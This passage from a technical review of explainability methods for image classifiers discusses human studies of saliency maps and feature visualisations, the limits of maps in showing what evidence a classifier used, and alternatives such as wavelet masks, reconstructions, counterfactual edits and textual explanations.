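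In the distinction task, participants saw the explanations for four possible classes and tried to choose the correct class, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly in 71.2% of cases when the classifier was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong. Participants also tried to identify which class the classifier had predicted, and succeeded in 69.2% of cases when it was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. The maps therefore contained some information about what the classifier had predicted, but hardly any about whether it was mistaken. Here too, scores for locating the object had little relation to people's choices.

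Participants nevertheless valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a classifier without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would switch to it for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving. They also rated their understanding slightly lower after learning how well they had done on the tasks, which suggests the explanations had seemed clearer than they were.

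### Synthetic images and photographs

Experiments on feature visualisations ask people to predict a unit's response instead of a class label. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used units from many layers of GoogLeNet. Participants saw images that excited a unit strongly and others that excited it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. The examples were either synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet.

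In the main experiment, ten people were 82% accurate with the synthetic images and 92% accurate with the photographs, while guessing would give 50%. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. With only one example image, accuracy was 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Choosing units that looked especially easy to interpret made no significant difference.

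The synthetic images were clearly informative, but this task gives photographs an advantage because the new images are photographs too. A person who sees gulls in every example may choose the new photograph with a gull, even if the unit responds only to the blue sky. Supporters of synthetic images argue that these images isolate what causes the response.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested that argument directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a different square covered. One square was placed to lower the activation as much as possible, and the other to lower it as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. Both copies showed the same scene, so recognising a typical subject helped less than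 before.

With 50 online participants in each group, accuracy was 60% without example images and 68% with synthetic ones. It was between 66% and 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The synthetic images therefore gave people some causal information, but no significant advantage over the other kinds of example. People who saw no examples were still right 60% of the time, so they could often guess which part of the scene mattered. The squares were filled with the average colour of the pixels they covered, and the result may partly depend on that choice.

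Larger networks might be easier to understand if they have enough units for each feature to have its own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using nine networks, 767 units and more than 130,000 answers. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

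Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand. For all nine networks, people's accuracy with photographs was about 80%, and photographs helped more than synthetic images. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The 80% figure overstates how well people understood the units, because the two photographs in each question had extreme activations. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose photographs with less extreme activations, accuracy fell sharply.

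### Better images, better tasks and trained users

These results may partly reflect the poor quality of the synthetic images. In the 2023 experiment, synthetic images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes were significantly more helpful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, although photographs were still better. Zimmermann and colleagues also point out that researchers had developed the standard procedure mainly for GoogLeNet, so it may have put newer networks at a disadvantage. They adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity penalty for each network, but could not revisit every choice. These experiments did not test MACO, VITAL or EnergyDPS, whose images might be more useful, but would have to beat ordinary photographs on the same task to show it.

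*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE's tasks for asking people to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, and for assuming that every piece of an explanation makes sense by itself. HIVE also hid the activation values from participants and grouped the stored patches by class, which doesn't match the way many of these classifiers reach a decision. These objections are reasonable for the ProtoPNet and ProtoTree results, but weaker for the Grad-CAM results, where people chose between complete maps.

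A task can also require something the method was never meant to provide. A faithful map of a wrong prediction should show what misled the classifier, but a person who doesn't know the bird species may be unable to tell that the prediction is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues' dog experiment has the same problem. Colin and colleagues' test suits saliency maps better because participants only have to predict what the classifier will do, and the maps helped them on two of the three tasks.

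Trained users may not do better. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between lay participants and people familiar with convolutional networks. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet task with 11 machine-learning researchers, who averaged 68.0% with Grad-CAM and 76.7% with similar training photographs, compared with 72.6% and 76.1% for lay participants. These figures show no sign of a benefit from training, but they can't rule one out because there were only five researchers in one group and six in the other.

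Knowing the subject of the images may matter more than knowing about neural networks. A radiologist could recognise that a marked region has no medical relevance, and an ornithologist could check whether a marked feature separates two species. Kim and colleagues say an ideal evaluation would involve such experts in their actual work, but like most of the researchers above, they recruited people online who had no particular knowledge of the images.

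## What can a saliency map not show?

A saliency map gives each location one number, so it can show where the evidence for a class is but not what that evidence is. For example, two bird species may differ in the colour, texture or shape of the same body part, and a map that highlights this part does not show which of these differences the classifier used.

Suppose two species differ only in the wing, which is red and striped in one and plain yellow in the other. The table gives the probability that each of two classifiers assigns to the red-winged species for a photograph of it. The first classifier relies only on colour and the second only on stripes.

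| Change to the wing | Classifier that uses colour | Classifier that uses stripes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| covered with grey | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| turned yellow, stripes kept | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| stripes removed, red kept | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Occlusion and learned masks with a grey replacement remove everything at a location at once, so they compare only the first two rows. Both classifiers therefore get the same map, and the map for a photograph of the yellow-winged species would also mark the wing.

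By default, LIME replaces a superpixel with its average colour, which would remove the wing's stripes but keep the red. If one superpixel covered the wing exactly, LIME would mark it only for the classifier that uses stripes. Comparing maps made with different replacements could therefore reveal some of what a classifier relies on, but a single map doesn't.

### Similar maps for different species

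Gulshad and Smeulders object that the difference between two classes may lie in an inconspicuous colour or texture, or be spread over much of the object. In their example, a classifier correctly labelled a photograph "red winged blackbird" but mislabelled it after they added slight adversarial noise. The saliency maps for the two versions looked much the same. They suggest that attributes explain the error better, since the value for "orange wing" fell and the value for "red head", typical of the red-faced cormorant, rose.

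They obtained these attributes by training a separate matrix $W$ to convert the features $\theta(x)$ that a ResNet-152 computes for an image into a list of attribute values, $A(x) = \theta(x)W$. An attribute-based classifier then chooses the class whose known list of attributes is nearest to $A(x)$. An object detector, trained on other photographs, draws boxes around the parts that match the most distinctive attributes.

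They compared this classifier with a general one on CUB, the collection of 200 bird species that Hendricks and colleagues had used. With the weakest noise they tried, the general classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to 31%, while the attribute-based classifier's fell only about 20 points from 76.9%. On two datasets with less similar classes, both classifiers lost about the same amount of accuracy. Gulshad and Smeulders suggest that similar species share many attributes, which means many attribute values have to change before the label changes.

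They also conclude from the drops in accuracy that attributes explain the errors well, but this follows almost automatically because the attribute-based classifier picks the class whose attributes are nearest to the predicted ones. Whenever it makes an error, the predicted attributes must have been nearer to the wrong class.

The smaller fall on CUB is a problem if the attributes are meant to explain the general classifier. On noisy images, the attribute-based classifier was still right about 57% of the time and the general one 31%. If both received the same images, the attribute-based classifier chose the right species for at least a quarter of them while the general classifier chose a wrong one. The attributes come from a separate predictor, so someone would have to test whether they are faithful to the general classifier, just as for a saliency map.

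The boxes can also mislead. In one noisy image, the attribute predictor returned "black tail", an attribute of the wrong class that was not visible, and the detector drew a box in the wrong place.

The case against saliency maps rests on illustrated examples. Gulshad and Smeulders did not measure how often the maps for right and wrong answers look alike, or test whether people learn more from attributes. They cite Grad-CAM for the maps they criticise, but it is not one of the introspective methods they list. Similar maps may be faithful, since noise can change the label by changing how the classifier responds to the same wing. The invented classifiers show that the criticism is still sound in principle, but it concerns what a map can express rather than how accurate it is.

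### Masks over patterns and channels

One way to add information about *what* is to apply the mask to something other than pixels. CartoonX, which Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, applies it to wavelet coefficients. A wavelet is a small pattern of light and dark with a particular size, position and orientation, and its coefficient measures how much of that pattern the image contains. If $h$ is the list of coefficients for a photograph $x$, the search has the form

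$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_v\Big[ d\big( f(x),\; f(T(s \odot h + (1 - s) \odot v)) \big) \Big] + \lambda \|s\|_1$$

where $s$ is the mask, $v$ is a random replacement for the coefficients, $T$ turns coefficients back into an image, and $d$ measures the change in the classifier's output. This is close to the preservation game, with coefficients in place of pixels.

For example, if two neighbouring pixels have brightness 0.9 and 0.1, the simplest wavelet description consists of their average, 0.5, and half their difference, 0.4. A pixel mask can remove one pixel or the other, but a coefficient mask can set the difference to zero. Both pixels then have brightness 0.5, which removes the stripe while preserving the overall brightness. However, if the same mask applies to all three colour channels, it can't separate a wing's redness from its brightness.

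*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) justifies the choice of wavelets by noting that most photographs consist largely of smooth regions separated by edges, which wavelets can describe with few coefficients. Penalising the coefficients therefore produces simplified, cartoon-like pictures, whereas the same search over pixels produces jittery ones. The paper argues that cartoon-like pictures are easier to interpret, but their smoothness comes from the wavelets and the penalty, so it isn't evidence that the classifier relies on smooth shapes.

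Kolek and colleagues report that CartoonX is particularly informative about misclassifications, and that it preserves the classifier's output better than earlier methods with fewer coefficients. Counting coefficients may favour wavelets, because a single wavelet coefficient can describe a much larger area than a single pixel.

*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) replaces wavelets with shearlets, which better represent edges in many directions. Its method, ShearletX, also drops the smoothness penalty that other mask methods use, so it can separate a fine texture from its surroundings. The explanation consists of a few edges, textures and smooth parts of the photograph. Without the penalty, however, the sparsity constraint has to prevent the kind of artefacts that Fong and Vedaldi found.

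Wavelets and shearlets were chosen by mathematicians and needn't match the patterns a network detects. Fong and colleagues instead applied their fixed-area mask to channels inside GoogLeNet. A channel is the grid of one filter's responses across the image, and the layer they chose has 528 channels of 14 by 14 values. The mask has one value per channel, and removing a channel sets all its responses to zero. They searched for the best mask at 21 sizes, from one channel to all 528, and kept the smallest that produced a logit at least as high as the intact photograph's. In one example, 25 channels were enough.

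A list of 25 channel numbers means little to a person, so they turned it into a picture by feature inversion, a search for an image whose activations match a given pattern:

$$I^* = \underset{I}{\arg\max}\; \big( m_{a^*} \odot \Phi_l(x) \big) \cdot \Phi_l(I)$$

Here $\Phi_l(x)$ is the layer's activations for the photograph, and $m_{a^*}$ is the channel mask. The search is a form of activation maximisation in which each unit's weight is its response to the photograph. If the striped red wing produces a response of 3 in a channel for red and 2 in a channel for stripes, the search without a mask favours both. With a mask that keeps only the red channel, it favours only red. Comparing the two pictures can therefore show which patterns the class score depended on. The grids also preserve positions, so the picture should place each pattern roughly where it occurred.

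This method combines learned masks with activation maximisation and relies on the assumptions of both. Setting a channel to zero has to be a fair way to remove it, and the picture depends on an image prior. Fong and colleagues give only example pictures and did not test whether they help people or match what the classifier computes. They also found the most important channel for each class by averaging the masks over that class's ImageNet validation photographs. They picture two of these channels, and both look highly specific to their classes.

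### Pictures made from one photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts activation maximisation from a photograph instead of noise. For the unit that outputs the larger of two pixel values, a search from the photograph $(1, 0.2)$ brightens the first pixel, which produced the response, whereas a search from noise might brighten the second. The changes to the photograph can show both where the unit responds and what it responds to.

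The result has to resemble the photograph while exciting the unit more strongly. The paper reports that a particular combination of image representation, random transformations and penalties achieves this, and that the network processes the altered images along a natural circuit, roughly the same internal pathway it uses for ordinary images. If so, the method avoids the problem Geirhos and colleagues found with visualisations started from noise. But an image that increases a unit's response doesn't necessarily explain the unit's response to the original photograph. A unit that responds weakly to a patch of blue sky might respond more strongly after the search adds a wing there.

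Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi (2022), in *Perception Visualization*, reconstruct the photograph from the classifier's internal activations. They trained a decoder, a network that turns the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 back into an image, and combined its output with a Grad-CAM map:

$$p_c(u) = (1 - m_c(u)) + m_c(u)\, y(u)$$

Here $y$ is the reconstruction and $m_c$ is the map for class $c$. The picture $p_c$ is white where the map is 0 and shows the reconstruction where the map is 1.

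For a photograph of a cat and a laundry basket, Grad-CAM gave nearly the same map for both labels. In another photograph, the classifier mistook a neon sign for a television, and the reconstruction showed a rectangle like a screen. This suggests adding photographs of neon signs to the training data, a remedy that a map alone would not suggest.

A decoder could learn to restore every photograph accurately, which would hide the classifier's mistakes. To discourage this, the training loss also compares the classifier's activations for the original photograph and its reconstruction. A second decoder, trained on 8,000 ImageNet photographs instead of the original dataset, produced similar reconstructions in the examples shown.

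Giulivi and colleagues showed 30 photographs to 98 people, mostly students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each photograph came with either a Grad-CAM map or a perception visualisation, and participants tried to pick the classifier's prediction from a short list.

| Shown with the photograph | Participants | Classifier wrong (14 photographs) | Classifier right (16 photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
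| Grad-CAM map | 58 | 8.3% | 95.9% |
| perception visualisation | 40 | 35.0% | 75.5% |

Perception visualisations helped people identify wrong predictions but made them worse at identifying right ones. Over all 30 photographs, people's accuracy was about 57% with perception visualisations and 55% with Grad-CAM. If they identified right and wrong predictions at the same rates for a classifier that is right 80% of the time, their accuracy would be about 67% with perception visualisations and 78% with Grad-CAM. The visualisations therefore suit someone who already knows that a prediction is wrong and wants to find out why.

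Some of the improvement on wrong predictions may not come from information in the pictures. People with Grad-CAM scored far below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because they named an object they could see. Blurry reconstructions may have made others less confident in the obvious answer, which would raise their score towards 25%. The gain from 25% to 35% is better evidence that the pictures contained information about the error. More people also seem to have abandoned the survey when shown perception visualisations, so those who finished may have been unusually patient.

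The reconstruction uses everything the layer encodes, so it isn't specific to a class. Only the Grad-CAM map selects which parts to show. If the layer encodes both the colour and the stripes of a wing, the picture can show both, even when the class score depends only on colour.

### Editing the image until the label changes

Unlike a saliency map, a counterfactual explanation shows what would have to change for the classifier to give another label. In the wing example, the last two rows of the table are counterfactual tests, and they immediately distinguish the two classifiers. Finding such changes automatically is difficult.

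In 2019, Yash Goyal and colleagues proposed replacing a region of the photograph with a region from a photograph of another class. If swapping a red wing for a yellow one changes the label, a person learns more than they would from a map of the wing. But the wings also differ in their stripes, so the swap doesn't show whether the colour or the stripes mattered. Gulshad and Smeulders also object that the two photographs need a similar scale, viewpoint and lighting, and that searching for regions to swap takes a lot of computation.

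Elliott, Law and Russell (2021), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, look for a small edit to the photograph itself. They define the margin $M_i(x')$ as the score of the original class $i$ minus the highest score of any other class, so the label changes when the margin drops below zero. They then minimise

$$\big(M_i(x') - T\big)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l \in L} \big\| C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x) \big\|^2 + \lambda \|x' - x\|^2$$

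where $T$ is a negative target and $C^{(l)}$ is the output of layer $l$. Without the middle term, this is an ordinary search for an adversarial example, and if the network is linear between the two images, the edit is just the gradient rescaled. The middle term penalises large changes in the chosen layers. It is there to stop the search from exploiting tiny changes that grow as they pass through the network, and it concentrates the edit on the object.

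People still can't see the resulting edits, so Elliott and colleagues measure the size of the change at each pixel, blur the result and present it as a saliency map. This loses any information about what changed, even though the work began with a counterfactual question. The maps do improve localisation, with an error of 43%, compared with 46% without the middle term and 52% for extremal perturbations. However, Elliott and colleagues chose the layers using half of the 2,000 photographs in this test. In the pointing game, their maps scored 85.1%, below the 88.0% for extremal perturbations.

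Making an edit that people can see usually requires stronger assumptions about images. Many medical methods use a generator to turn a healthy scan into a diseased one. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* objects that this explains one black box with another. Fel and colleagues saw the same problem in using generators for activation maximisation.

The paper's own method starts from a scan that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar scan that it labels diseased. It looks up a set of pixels in the second scan that is sufficient for the label, or both sufficient and necessary, and takes their brightness values. It then moves the pixels in a small rectangle of the first scan step by step towards those values until the label changes, trying a larger rectangle if the small one isn't enough. A clinician can choose where the rectangle goes, and a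 final step softens its edges.

The tests covered 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled negative. With sets that were both sufficient and necessary, the method changed the label for 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin photographs while staying within chosen limits on visual difference. It did best under strict limits. For skin lesions, generators succeeded more often when the limits allowed larger changes, but some of their outputs showed a completely different lesion.

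These edits show where changing the image is enough to change the classifier's output, and which brightness values do so. They show little about shape, because the method transfers a sorted list of values without their arrangement. They can still help someone check the classifier, since it shouldn't treat a rectangle of tumour-like brightness as a tumour. The available edits also depend on the collection of diseased scans, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether clinicians find the edits useful.

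### From features to words

Words can name a colour or texture directly. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) tried to derive such words from the features behind a particular prediction. Their method, TEXTER, uses integrated gradients to find the six units that contribute most to the class score. It then uses MACO, the activation maximisation method with fixed wave strengths, to make a synthetic image that activates all six together.

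TEXTER describes that image by converting the classifier's features for it into the feature space of CLIP, a model that gives matching images and phrases similar lists of numbers. It then selects the three closest phrases from about 130 that a language model and a vision-language model wrote for the predicted class. For one photograph of a cat, TEXTER returned "whisker spots", while an earlier method, Text-To-Concept, which uses features of the whole photograph, returned "cushions".

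The synthetic images usually keep the original label if TEXTER uses suitable units. A vision transformer gave the original label to only 11% of its synthetic images when TEXTER used ordinary units, but to 99% when it used units from a sparse autoencoder. For a ResNet-50, the autoencoder lowered the figure from 92% to 83%.

It is less clear whether the words are right. The table gives the ResNet-50 results. The first two columns measure how well CLIP matches the phrases to images, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For the last two columns, Yamauchi and colleagues used a segmentation model to mark the region each phrase described, then inserted or deleted these regions in 100 PASCAL VOC photographs.

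| Phrases | Match with synthetic images | Match with photographs | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random choice from the list | 0.231 | 0.308 | 0.482 | 0.300 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.231 | 0.317 | 0.481 | 0.308 |
| TEXTER | 0.238 | 0.311 | 0.490 | 0.280 |

TEXTER matches the synthetic images best, but it chose its phrases from those same images. On the original photographs, Text-To-Concept does better, as Yamauchi and colleagues expected, because that method describes everything visible. The insertion and deletion results are more independent evidence for TEXTER, which led on all five networks they tested. For the ResNet-50, though, its lead over randomly chosen phrases is small. The list contains only phrases that suit the class, so even a random choice will often sound reasonable.

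The synthetic image can also introduce content of its own. For a photograph labelled "bee eater", two transformers produced phrases about pairs of birds, such as "pair bonding behavior". Yamauchi and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers use relations and context. But they note that MACO tends to repeat patterns across an image, which could make one bird look like two. They describe small crops of the synthetic image to reduce this problem, but do not test whether the repetition explains these phrases.

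Yamauchi and colleagues accept that a plausible phrase may not describe the evidence the classifier used. They also point out that "cat body" and "striped pattern" would mark mostly the same region, so deleting that region can't show which phrase is right.
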